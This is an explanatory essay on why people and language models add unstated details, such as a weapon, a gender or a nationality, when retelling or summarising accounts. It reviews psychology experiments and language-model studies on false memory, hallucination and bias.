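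It is uncertain how well such chains represent rumours outside the laboratory. Participants could not ask questions, and most of them spoke in front of an audience. Allport and Postman thought that nearly all the artificial conditions made the retellings more accurate than real rumours. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, tested this by planting a rumour and found no sign that people distorted it, though people did speculate and start new rumours, especially when the matter was important to them.

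### How the razor study itself changed in the retelling

The participants in the razor study were not witnesses, but writers on eyewitness testimony have often cited it as evidence that racial stereotypes make witnesses misremember what they saw. Treadway and McCloskey pointed out these errors in *Cite unseen* (1987). In *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989), they argued that inaccurate accounts of the study had spread throughout the field and that the claim about witnesses rests on them.

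A caption in a psychology textbook, Macmillan's *Spreading Rumors*, shows such a change. It correctly explains that people passed the story on to others, but then says that "people's memories of the event" came to fit racial stereotypes and that eventually the man with the razor "was remembered as Black". The people in the chain remembered only what someone had told them, not the event itself. The caption also leaves out that this happened in only some of the chains.

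Writers who made these errors seem to have changed the study to fit a script. In a typical experiment on eyewitness memory, participants see an event and later try to recall it. A writer who half remembers the razor study can easily replace its unusual procedure with this familiar one. But the change also makes the study more useful in a chapter about witnesses, so a writer could have made the same error for that reason, without following a script. We can't tell which explanation is right from the published texts alone.

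In *Rumours greatly exaggerated*, Boon and Davies (1987) showed 107 students slides of a knife attack on the London Underground. Half the students saw a white man attack another white man, and the other half saw a white man attack a Black man. After 45 minutes, the students wrote a short account of what had happened. They also chose between the original slide and one that showed the wrong man as the attacker. The order of the two tasks varied.

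Students who had seen a Black man and a white man were less accurate than those who had seen two white men, but only when they chose between the slides before writing their account. This result is much weaker than the one in the popular version of the razor study. It also can't be firmly attributed to the stereotype, because no group saw the Black man hold the knife. If students in such a group had wrongly put the knife in the white man's hand just as often, the errors would show confusion about who did what rather than a stereotype.

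### Inference, reconstruction or guessing

Suppose a student writes that the nurse took John's blood pressure, which the story didn't mention. The student may have inferred this while reading and stored it with the rest of the story. Or she may have stored only what the story said, then used her script for a doctor's visit to reconstruct the parts she had forgotten. She may also remember nothing about this part of the visit and write a likely guess, because the experimenter asked for the story and she has space left on the page.

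Bower and colleagues described the full copy model, a version of the idea that people infer the missing parts of a story while reading it. In this model, the reader stores the complete script and marks each action as stated or unstated. The marks fade with time, and the reader can then no longer tell which actions the story stated. The reader also stores a typical receptionist if the story doesn't describe one, and the paper gives the example of "a young woman in a white uniform". This example is an illustration rather than a result, but it shows how a script for a doctor's visit could add a gender and an age to a story that mentions neither.

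The full copy model can't easily explain why a story about a dentist affects memory for a story about a doctor, since in that model the reader stores each story separately. Bower and colleagues therefore preferred a partial copy model. In this model the reader stores only the stated actions, but reading about one part of a visit also slightly activates their general knowledge of the other parts. When the reader later sees a test sentence, they first look for it in their memory of that story. If it isn't there, they check how active the corresponding part of the script is, and if it is very active, they conclude that they probably read the sentence. A second story about a similar visit raises this activation, which explains the higher ratings.

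Several findings suggest that expectations already affect memory while people are reading or watching. In the Nancy experiment, students who knew about the worry recognised real sentences less well than the others did. If they had used the worry only to fill gaps at recall, they should have recognised those sentences just as well. Owens and colleagues think these students focused on linking events to the pregnancy and stored fewer of the details.

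The knife experiment suggests that errors can also arise after people see an event. If the students had seen the knife in the wrong hand from the start, they should have chosen the wrong slide whether or not they had already written an account. But the order of the account and the test made a difference, so the error probably arose at the test, though writing the account first may have strengthened a correct memory.

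Bower and colleagues predicted that people would add expected details more often as they forgot the exact text. Tuckey and Brewer's witnesses did not show this pattern across interviews, which counts against a simple version of the idea that people reconstruct what they forget from what they expect. But the repeated interviews may have kept the memory fresh, or witnesses may have repeated their earlier answers.

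Guessing is hard to rule out, but it can't explain everything. Unstated actions received an average rating of 3.91, just below the middle of a seven-point scale, as one might expect from people who are unsure and rely on what is likely. In the experiment with the ambiguous bag, however, witnesses also reported more false memories that involved "conscious recollection", meaning that they said they remembered the detail itself rather than just knowing or assuming it had been there. People who know they are guessing have no reason to say this. Psychologists have the same dispute about the word-list test, in which people falsely remember the word "sleep".

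The explanations call for different remedies. Telling people not to guess should remove details they know to be guesses, but it won't remove details they sincerely but wrongly remember. Preventing those errors would require changing how people take in the story or letting them check it again before they retell it.

### Surprising details that survive

People often remember the unusual parts of a story better than the typical ones. In the last experiment by Bower and colleagues, 24 students read stories about routines that something interrupted. The researchers give the example of a customer who can't read the menu because it is in French. The students recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the usual actions and 32% of the irrelevant details. The researchers suggest that readers took the interruption to be the point of the story.

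Viljoen found something similar when he showed 60 people one of two films of a car hijacking, one typical by South African standards and the other untypical. Those who saw the untypical hijacking recalled it more accurately. The films necessarily differed in their details, so some of the untypical details may simply have been easier to remember. The two groups also recalled the hijackers' behaviour equally well.

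Stangor and McMillan (1992) combined the results of many studies on memory for expected and unexpected information about individuals and groups. People generally remembered unexpected information better. They appeared to remember expected information better only when researchers used recognition tests and didn't correct for people's tendency to say yes to anything plausible. This tendency makes people seem to remember expected details well, because they accept the true ones along with the false ones. The finding supports the idea that guessing accounts for some of the errors.

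Alba and Hasher (1983) questioned whether memory depends on schemas as much as psychologists had assumed. They argued that people often store far more detail than schema theories allow and distort it less. The recall figures from Bower and colleagues fit this view, since students wrote down two to four times as many stated actions as unstated ones, even after reading 18 similar stories.

People can remember a surprise well and still add an expected detail elsewhere in the same story. Lew and Howe write that details irrelevant to a schema tend to be more memorable and less open to false recollection than relevant ones. If the station account had included the robber apologising and giving back the SIM card, most people would probably keep that in a retelling. They might still add a knife, because the account leaves open whether he had one.

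But Bartlett's readers sometimes left out the ghosts, which were also surprising. This is probably because the ghosts made little sense to readers in Cambridge, while the students understood the interruptions in the restaurant stories. An unexpected detail may survive better when the listener understands why it matters. That would be a problem for people whose accounts describe customs or circumstances unfamiliar to the person retelling them.

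### Why the purpose of a retelling matters

In most of these experiments, people tried to repeat a story as exactly as they could. Outside the laboratory they usually have another aim, such as amusing a friend or getting something from an official, and they adjust the story to suit that aim and what the listener already knows. *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories* (Tversky and Marsh, 2000) mentions an experiment in which people described a visit to the doctor in more detail to imaginary Martians than to their peers. Peers already know that such a visit usually includes a waiting room. Tellers therefore leave out details on purpose when they expect the listener to share their script, and the usual detail that the listener fills in will often be right, unlike the knife in the station example.

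To study the effect of purpose, Tversky and Marsh gave 75 students a story about their first week with two new roommates. Each roommate did nine sociable things, nine annoying things and nine neutral ones. A third of the students then wrote a letter recommending one roommate to a fraternity or sorority, a third wrote to the housing office to complain about one, and the rest wrote down what they could remember about one. The researchers chose the roommate and the type of letter, so the letters did not reflect the students' own opinions.

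The letters with a purpose contained an average of 4.2 judgements that went beyond the story, such as "David is a slob", while the neutral descriptions contained 0.4. Nearly all of these judgements fit the letter's purpose. A student who had to complain about David treated a few annoying acts as a character flaw, while one who had to recommend him would have called him fun-loving based on the same week. Some of the judgements are fair inferences and others are additions, but the researchers did not count the two separately. Still, the contrast between the letters shows that retelling can add such details even when the source is the same.

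Writing the letters also changed what the students remembered. When they later recalled the original story, their errors tended to match the letter they had written. For example, those who had complained about one roommate sometimes blamed that roommate for the other's annoying behaviour, although they had rarely made this mistake in the letter. The students had all read the story before they knew which letter they would write, so they could not have drawn these biased inferences while reading. This is good evidence that people can also reconstruct a story afterwards. In a further experiment, the students' memories became biased even though their letters contained few or no specific facts. Repeating selected facts therefore can't explain the whole effect. Tversky and Marsh conclude that the students had formed a schema of the roommate that later guided their recall.

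Wanting to entertain is enough to change how people retell a story. Dudukovic and colleagues had 63 students read about a bartender's hectic night, in which one woman went into labour at the bar and another spilled wine over a white suit. A third of the students retold the story three times over four days to amuse an audience of friends. Another third retold it as often, but as precisely as they could, as if to a police officer or lawyer. The rest did not retell it. Both kinds of retelling were about the same length, but the entertaining ones had more words for emotions, certainty and doubt, and fewer for what people saw, heard or felt. A judge who did not know which instructions the students had received rated the entertaining retellings 3.2 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 4.2 for the precise ones.

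People seem to accept such changes as a normal part of telling stories. Dudukovic and colleagues cite a study by Marsh and Tversky in which people kept diaries of the stories they told about their own lives. They admitted to distorting 61% of their stories in some way but called only 42% inaccurate.

At the end of the bartender experiment, all the students had to write down the original story exactly. Those who had practised telling it accurately recalled the most events and exaggerated the least. But all three groups, including the students who had told it for laughs, did equally well on a recognition test, where they only had to say whether an event had been in the story.

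## Why a language model fills a gap in an account

A model's training text describes a vast number of robberies, and learning to predict such text gives the model something much like a script. The station account makes a certain kind of event probable, and that kind of event makes certain details probable, such as the knife. The model then has to write a fluent sentence in which one of those details would fit.

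### From the account to the knife

Let *k* stand for a kind of event that the account might describe, such as a robbery, a prank or a quarrel over a borrowed phone. The probability of a detail is then:

P(detail | account) = Σₖ P(k | account) × P(detail | k)

For each kind of event, we multiply the probability that the account describes it by the probability that such an event includes the detail, and add up the results. The numbers below are illustrative, and the second row combines all events other than robberies.

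| Kind of event | Probability given the account | Probability of a weapon in such an event | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.362 |

The total comes almost entirely from the first row, so it depends heavily on how clearly the wording points to a robbery. If the wording had been "asked" instead of "told", and this lowered the probability of a robbery to 0.5, the probability of a weapon would fall to 0.21.

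People who have seen a weapon usually mention it, so an account that mentions none is some evidence that there wasn't one. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that, once we know the kind of event, the rest of the account gives no more evidence about a weapon. Suppose victims of armed robberies mention the weapon 80% of the time. Out of 100 robberies, 40 involve a weapon, and 8 of those 40 victims leave it out. The other 60 victims have no weapon to mention. So of the 68 accounts that mention no weapon, only 8, or 12%, come from armed robberies. Using this figure lowers the total from 0.362 to about 0.11. If a model's retelling reflects how common weapons are in robberies but not the fact that the victim mentioned none, it will make the knife seem much more likely than it is.

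The model's general picture of robberies may also be wrong. It learns from texts, and people write more news stories and novels about armed robberies than about ones in which a man simply asks for a phone and gets it. The 0.4 it learns could therefore be higher than the true rate.

### Why good probabilities don't justify the knife

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things they call 36% likely happen 36% of the time. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model retells many accounts like this one, 36.2% of which really involved a weapon. If the model put a weapon in every retelling, it would be wrong about 64% of the time. If it put one in only 36.2% of its retellings, chosen at random, about 64% of those weapons would still be false, because the choice would not depend on which robbers were armed.

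When a model adds several details, they are even less likely to all be right. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the man was young and a 20% chance that he wanted drug money, and that these details and the weapon are independent. Then the chance that all three are right is only about 5%.

Adding the weapon would still be a problem if it were more likely. If 99% of such robbers were armed, one in a hundred added weapons would be false, and readers couldn't tell which one. More importantly, the teller didn't mention a weapon. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) treats the source as the only reference for a summary and doesn't allow outside knowledge to override it. By this standard, a faithful retelling should not say the robber had a weapon unless that is certain.

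However, the probability that a model will write that the man had a weapon can differ from the probability that he had one. A retelling can leave out any mention of a weapon without implying that the man was unarmed. A model that has learned from many careful summaries should usually leave it out, even if it would call a weapon likely when asked. The formula therefore helps explain which detail a model adds when it fills a gap, but not why it fills the gap.

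### The word-list test in people

Inference, reconstruction and guessing are the three explanations for the details people add when they retell an account. Reconstruction should matter least for a model that still has the whole account in its input. Researchers can check this with the word-list test, which reliably produces false memories in people.

James Deese devised the test in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995), so psychologists call it the Deese–Roediger–McDermott test. People hear lists of words, each of which leaves out a word that the others suggest, such as "needle" for "thread", "pin", "sewing" and "haystack". In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words and wrote down what they remembered after each list. Although they were told not to guess, they wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists. When they were later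 shown words and asked which ones they had heard, they said they had heard 84% of the missing words, 86% of the listed words and 2% of unrelated words.

In a second experiment, with 30 students and lists of 15 words, false recall rose to 55%. The students also accepted the missing word as one they had heard for 81% of the lists they had been asked to write down and 72% of the others. In more than half of these cases, they said they remembered hearing the word rather than just knowing it had been there, so guessing is an unlikely explanation. Roediger and McDermott suggest that hearing "bed" and "dream" activates "sleep" in memory, perhaps without the listener noticing, and that people later mistake this activation for a memory of hearing the word.

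The direction of the association matters. Deese found that the more strongly the words on a list make people think of a missing word, the more often people wrongly recall it, with a correlation of 0.87. His list for "butterfly" produced no such errors, because "butterfly" makes people think of the words on the list but those words don't make them think of "butterfly". Likewise, whether a model adds a knife to the station account depends on how strongly "hand over my phone" suggests a knife, not on how easily a knife makes people think of robbery.

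### The same test in models

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, an earlier version of *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 12 word lists in one message. They then asked 168 questions about whether a particular word had been on a list. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Missing words accepted | Other unseen words accepted |
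|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 32% | 33% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

People accept about 70% of the related words missing from these lists. Gemma 2 9B shows a weaker version of this error. Qwen2 7B doesn't show it, because it accepted unrelated words as often as related ones, which suggests that it simply tends to answer yes.

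In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) found that GPT-4.1 accepted 11% of the missing words and 5% of other words that were not on the lists. This difference is far smaller than the one in the first experiment with students (84% and 2%), although they describe the effect as similar to the human one. Two smaller open models in their study rejected every missing word.

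A system that compares only meanings performs very differently. An *embedding* turns a text into a long series of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, converted 24 word lists this way. They counted a word as remembered if its numbers were close enough to those of the list, and set the threshold so that the system accepted no unrelated words. It accepted the missing word for 14 of the 24 lists (58.3%).

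The paper compares this with a human rate of about 55%, but that is how often Roediger and McDermott's students wrote down the missing word without having seen it. The embedding system only had to accept or reject a word, and on that kind of test the students accepted the missing word 72% to 84% of the time. The result also depends on the embedding. In their follow-up, *The Price of Meaning* (2026), Barman and colleagues tested another system, which accepted the missing word for only 5 of the 24 lists.

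The follow-up also gives a mathematical reason why such systems make this error. Suppose a system gives each word *x* a score that is a weighted sum of its numbers, and accepts any word that scores at least τ. Suppose also that the missing word *c* is a weighted average of the words on the list:

c = Σ aᵢxᵢ, where every aᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ aᵢ = 1

Then score(c) = Σ aᵢ × score(xᵢ), which is at least τ if every word on the list scores at least τ. Any threshold that accepts every word on the list therefore also accepts the missing one. Real words are only approximately such averages, but the paper shows that this still holds if the approximation is close enough, as it was for all 24 missing words.

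Barman and colleagues also put the lists in the prompt of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and asked whether each missing word had been on the list. It answered no every time. The paper attributes this to "explicit reasoning", although Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model that wasn't trained to reason at length. The paper also gives a simpler explanation, that the model could check the words in its input. The model's internal representations of the missing words were still very similar to those of the words on the list.

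This difference matters for chatbots that store notes about their users. Some systems search these notes by meaning, and the original conversation may no longer be in the model's input. The search returns only existing notes, so it can't add a knife to an account, but it could return a note about a different robbery. A model that writes a story from such a note is more like a person retelling from memory than a model summarising a text is.

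### What a word list can't show about a story

A model can lose track of facts in its input if there are enough of them. In *The Price of Meaning*, the same Qwen model answered questions about a fact almost perfectly when the prompt held fewer than 100 similar facts, but almost always failed when it held more than 200. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 980 pairs of made-up objects and locations. It recognised 97% to 99% of the real pairs, but it also accepted some false pairs made from the same items. It accepted 17% of these when each item appeared in only one pair, and 53% when each appeared in twenty. When retelling a long interview about several people, a model might therefore say that one man's knife belonged to another. That would distort a detail in the account rather than add one. The station account is far too short for this to be a problem.

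The word-list test also involves asking the model directly whether a word was present. When a model writes a summary, nobody asks it whether each detail was in the account. A model that rejects "sleep" can check what was on the list, but it may not make the same check before writing "knife".

A story also leaves questions open. A robber must have been either armed or unarmed, and he must have wanted the phone for some reason, whereas nothing about a list of words requires "sleep" to be on it or raises the question of whether it should be. A retelling has to connect events, so it is natural to supply a motive. *The Role of Episodic Memory in Storytelling* found that stories by GPT-3.5, a much older model, followed the usual course of events more than details specific to the occasion. The model was writing new stories rather than retelling accounts, so this shows what it produced when it had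 few details to work with.

The word-list results leave inference and guessing as possible explanations for why a model adds a weapon to a two-sentence account. The model may infer the weapon while processing the account, as a person might while reading, or it may have learned in training to guess rather than leave a gap.

### When stored knowledge competes with the text

A model that relies heavily on its training should struggle to retell a text that contradicts what it learned. Researchers call such a contradiction a *context–memory conflict*. Studies of these conflicts measure how closely a model keeps to a text, but they are only indirect evidence about additions such as the knife, which contradicts nothing in the station account.

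Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task that resembles retelling in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*. They gave nine open models short sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to write the facts as sentences. Some sets were true, some had real names and dates in the wrong places, and some contained invented names. The models scored only 0.05 points lower for faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, on the wrong facts than on the true ones. Telling the models to treat the facts as authoritative changed almost nothing.

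The two largest models added unsupported information in less than 1% of their outputs. The three smallest did so in about 4% of outputs for facts they had classified as true and 13% for facts they had classified as fictional. These figures come from an automatic judge, Kimi K3, which agreed fairly well with human annotators. With another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, as the judge, the penalty for wrong facts was more than three times as large.

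Some models did favor what they had learned in training over the input. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, although its instructions were to preserve every value. It corrected a detail rather than adding one, and it could do so because the battle is famous. Models have learned only what robberies are usually like, not what happened to this teller outside this station.

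How much a model relies on its stored knowledge also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the models gave the answer they had learned in training 24% of the time, and larger models tended to do so more often. Rewording the question could change this share by 80 percentage points or more. Replacing the bare statement with a longer passage that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models more likely to follow the text. A model may therefore add fewer details of its own when it retells a detailed account, because the account leaves fewer gaps.

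Other results suggest that newer models usually follow a single clear source. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models did so in 94% to 100% of cases. The paper also describes two ways a model can fail to do this. Attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier tokens, may lose part of the text. Feed-forward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training, may overwrite it. Either failure could cause a summary to replace an unusual reason with a more usual one, as the diabetes summary did.

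### How a common pattern hides a rare cue

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a related failure. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician. "North Korea" was so strongly associated with him that "singer" had too little effect on the answer. The researchers call this *knowledge overshadowing*, which occurs when two kinds of statement share most of their words and the model gives the answer that fits the more common kind in both cases.

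The study measured this effect with the ratio of two rates, R = HR / RR. HR is how often a model gives the common answer when the prompt contains the rare cue, which is an error. RR is how often it gives that answer when the prompt contains the common cue, which is correct. If R is near 1, replacing the common cue with the rare one makes almost no difference to how often the model gives the common answer.

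They trained models from scratch on artificial data so that they could control how often each pattern occurred. If the common pattern appears P times as often as the rare one, R follows this rule, where α and P₀ are constants:

R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

Each doubling of P therefore increases R by the same amount, whether P goes from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. R rises in the same way with model size and with the length of the prompt relative to the rare cue. The prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words and the cue, "singer", is one word, so the relative length is 7.

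Suppose the teller had written that the man was holding a toy gun. "Toy" would be the only rare cue in an account of about thirty words that otherwise fit an ordinary armed robbery. Overshadowing would make a model likely to drop "toy" and report a gun. The model would be distorting a detail rather than filling a gap, but its retelling would also include a weapon that wasn't there.

The formula shouldn't be used to predict how often this happens in summaries, because Zhang and colleagues mostly tested models on rare answers that they had learned in training and that weren't in the prompt. This may also explain why overshadowing grew with model size in these tests, while the larger models in the study by Kochelka and colleagues were more faithful. A larger model may have stronger learned associations and also be better at following a text in its prompt.

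### Irrelevant words that affect other details

The kind of event an account describes can make a detail likely, but unrelated words can also affect which details a model adds. For example, if a prompt says that a man likes yellow and asks a model to complete a sentence about his job, the model may make him a school bus driver. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this *semantic leakage* in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, and they found it in 13 models.

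A taste mentioned in a prompt can influence what a language model says about someone else. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this with prompts such as one in which Henry likes koalas and the model has to name Michael's favourite food. The answers of all nine models moved towards the irrelevant word, and four of the models showed more of this leakage when the names differed than when they matched. Exaggerating the importance of a person's tastes therefore can't fully explain the effect, because Henry's liking for koalas should affect only the model's picture of Henry.

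Chen and colleagues then told the models that someone had walked past a shop, such as a cosmetics store, and asked for the person's likely gender. Things associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14% to 35%. Averaged over everything they tried, encountering something had 73% of the effect of using it, for example by shopping at the store. In four models without chat training, mentioning such a thing nearly doubled the odds that the next word would be the stereotyped pronoun.

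If the station account had mentioned a cosmetics store next to the entrance, a model might therefore be more likely to describe the teller as a woman. This is a prediction, since the researchers used one-sentence prompts and asked for the gender directly. A summary can avoid stating a gender by writing "the victim", as the invented retelling does.

*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) notes that leakage may help keep a text coherent. Writers rarely mention a detail, such as a koala, for no reason, so what follows probably relates to it. A model that has learned this will be misled by an account of a real event, which contains things that just happened to be there. Better language skills may not remove the problem, since *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports that a study by Smilga found more leakage in larger models.

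### Whether training rewards a filled gap

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding some outputs over others. This can produce the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe. Suppose a grader gives one point for correctly saying whether the robber was armed and none for a wrong answer or no answer. On average, writing "armed" earns 0.362 points, writing "unarmed" earns 0.638, and leaving the gap open earns nothing. Rewarding guesses can therefore explain why a model fills the gap, but it can't by itself explain why the model chooses a knife, since "unarmed" scores higher. Something must also favour a detail that makes a better story.

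There is good evidence that rewarding only correct answers makes models fill gaps in mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) made problems unsolvable by removing necessary information. In one problem, someone erases one of a set of consecutive numbers from a blackboard, and the model has to work out which from the average of the rest. The altered version left out the starting number. A model rewarded only for correct answers assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

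Such training reduced the rate at which models answered that they didn't know by more than 80%. In one test set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that answer for only 8% of the unanswerable problems. The figure rose to 85% when the researchers made 10% of its training problems unanswerable and rewarded it for answering that it didn't know, so the change in reward was a cause of the model's behaviour. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) similarly argues that rewarding a final answer doesn't teach a model what to do when information is missing.

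Unlike a mathematics problem, which needs an answer, a retelling can be complete without mentioning a weapon, so the result probably applies more directly to forms. If a police report has a field for the weapon, or a clinical note has a heading for the examination, leaving it blank looks like failing to answer a question.

Developers also use *preference models*, which predict which of two answers people would like better, to decide what to reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that such models and similar automatic judges preferred the wordier of two answers 60% of the time and the more structured one 90% of the time. A language model that has to make a two-sentence account longer may invent details to do so, though this finding doesn't show that the judges prefer invented details. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives more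 direct evidence of the risk, although its model was answering questions rather than retelling accounts. When the researchers penalised answers for containing too few claims, the model became wordier late in training and less accurate.

Some grading rules permit likely additions. *LongNovel* (2026), a test for detecting hallucinations in summaries of novels, doesn't count "reasonable inference" as a hallucination. It also accepts any direct or indirect cause that a summary gives for an event. Under such rules, a motive like "to sell for drug money" might well pass. A developer who used them to reward a model would do little to train it to leave a motive unstated.

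Training on preferences can also make a model's outputs more alike. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) examines names that recur in models' stories, such as Elara and Elias. It cites research that attributes the loss of variety to a bias towards typical text, and other research that found the loss occurs in the stage where models learn from preferences. If the same happens in retellings, a weapon with a probability of 0.362 might appear in almost none of them or almost all of them, rather than in about a third. Someone who asked for five summaries of the station account and found a knife in all five could easily take the agreement as confirmation.

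## Gender, race and nationality in model summaries

Even if a model adds a knife to all five of its summaries of an account, the knife may be unrelated to who the people in the account are. To check, researchers compare the model's summaries of *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of one account that differ in a single cue, such as a name.

Suppose the station account had named the robber and the teller had mentioned a bruised wrist, and a model summarized two versions that differed only in the robber's name. If just one summary calls the robber a foreigner, the model has added a detail. If just one leaves out the bruise, the model has dropped content. If both mention the bruise but only one opens with it, the model has shifted the emphasis. Researchers may call any of these results bias.

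### Nationalities guessed from names

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than nine thousand people from fifteen countries. They replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country and left the rest unchanged, including the stated nationality. Then they had two older models, BART and PEGASUS, summarise the altered paragraphs.

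One paragraph described Antoine Richard, a former sprinter from France who had won the French 100 metres title five times. When the researchers changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara, BART wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother." The paragraph mentioned neither Tokyo nor his parents.

The table gives the share of summaries that stated the nationality suggested by the new name instead of the one in the text.

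| Origin of the new name | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| The Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% |

PEGASUS probably made fewer of these errors because it copied longer stretches of the original. Both models made the most errors with Asian names. Their training data may have included text about the real Tsukahara, so the researchers repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. Error rates were still higher for Chinese (26%) and Vietnamese (32%) names than for German (4%) and French (2%) names.

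The researchers also asked the models to complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" before training them to summarise. The better a model matched a country's names to that country, the more often its summaries later invented that nationality, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Training BART on other news summaries, or adjusting fewer of its parameters, made such errors rarer but left the pattern across countries much the same. The model's earlier learning about names therefore seems to determine which nationality it invents, while its summarisation training affects how often it invents one.

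This could have a cause other than a stereotype about Asian people. Ladhak and colleagues point out that Vietnamese and Korean each belong largely to one country, whereas Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania, so a Swahili name identifies a country less clearly.

The invented parents fill a gap in the text by reconciling a Japanese name with a French career, but the false nationalities contradict what the text says. Ladhak and colleagues did not test paragraphs that leave the nationality open, where nothing in the text would constrain the model. Their rates also shouldn't be applied to other models. When Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues repeated the test in *AdvSumm* (2025), a version of BART made the error in 5.61% of summaries and Flan-T5 in only 0.76%.

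### Invented men in news summaries

A model can also add people who are not in the source. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, call it *hallucination bias* when these added people belong mostly to one group. They call it *inclusion bias* when a model is more likely to mention people from one group than equally prominent people from another. Their broadest term, *representation bias*, covers any difference, harmful or not, between summaries of articles that differ only in the group they are about.

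Ordinary news articles are a poor test of these biases because the articles already treat men and women differently. In two widely used collections, 62% and 74% of the gendered words were male. Articles with mostly male words were more often about sport, and those with mostly female words about family. Steen and Markert used very simple summarising programs to show how misleading this can be. Judged against equal numbers of male and female words, a program that picked three sentences at random looked biased, and one they designed to favour men in sports articles and women in family articles looked the least biased.

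They therefore made their own test set from 683 newswire articles. They changed first names, titles and pronouns to make 20 versions of each article, and in each version half of the people were men and half women. They measured inclusion bias with the odds that a summary mentions a person from each group. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the more and the less favoured group, the score is:

[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] − 1

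A score of 0 means that gender makes no difference. The seven models, which included three sizes of Llama 2, scored between 0.00 and 0.04. A score of 0.04 would result if summaries mentioned 50% of the women and 49% of the men. To check that the test could detect a bias, the researchers told one model to focus on women, and its score rose to 0.71, equivalent to mentioning 50% of the women and 37% of the men. The original result is therefore good evidence that these models did not choose whom to mention by gender, at least when summarizing news.

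Between 81% and 94% of the invented people whose gender the researchers could classify were men. In the three Llama 2 models, most of these men were people in the news at the time, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. The models had either restored a name that the researchers had changed or added a first name where the article gave only a surname. These names came from information about particular men in the models' training data, so the result is weak evidence of whether the models would present an unknown person in the news as a man. BART and PEGASUS also credited articles to journalists who hadn't written them. One version of BART named the BBC contributor Farai Sevenzo 352 times.

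The same version of BART also added a detail that did depend on gender. When an article reported that Melissa Levin had received an appointment, the summary called her the company's "first female executive", which the article did not say. The phrases "first woman" and "first female" appeared 23 times in the model's summaries, "first man" once and "first male" never. These cases were few among thousands of summaries, and the other models showed no such pattern. But a test for stereotyped additions should look for this kind of result, because the researchers had changed only the person's gender and the model added a claim about her career.

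Steen and Markert repeated the inclusion test with names typical of Black and white Americans. Only one model showed a clear difference, and it mentioned people with Black-associated names more often. They chose not to count the race of invented people, because they would have needed a program that guesses race from names.

### When the text leaves gender open

The station account never reveals the teller's gender, because "I" doesn't indicate one. A third-person retelling often needs a pronoun, so it can be awkward to leave the gender unspecified, even though the teller had no reason to mention it.

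In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested what models do in this situation. They paid 100 people to write 640 short texts, such as messages and emails. Each text is about a person identified by name, job, title or family relationship. Some texts use "he", "she" or "they" for this person, and others use no pronoun. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now superseded, rewrote every text twice, once as journalism and once to make it funnier.

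When a text used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases. When the text used "they" or no pronoun, they commonly added a gender and followed the stereotype if there was one, so a nurse became "she" and a doctor "he". For people described neutrally, such as a "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she". In one text a social worker discusses grants for adapting a grandmother's house, and Gemini called the social worker "the nice lady".

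The models also gave a gender to some writers who hadn't stated one. One writer described an argument with a park warden after straying into a national park while hunting. GPT-4o wrote that a local hunter "found himself in a confrontation". Another writer announced, "Kelsey and I are getting married!" and looked forward to calling her "my wife". Gemini wrote that Kelsey had agreed to make "an honest man" of the writer, who could have been a woman. These additions were clear but rare. Together with several other kinds of error outside the main count, they affected 2.2% of the data.

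At least one of the changes that Kotek and colleagues list adds no new detail. Gemini replaced Regina's "spouse" with "husband", but the original text had already implied this by calling the spouse "him".

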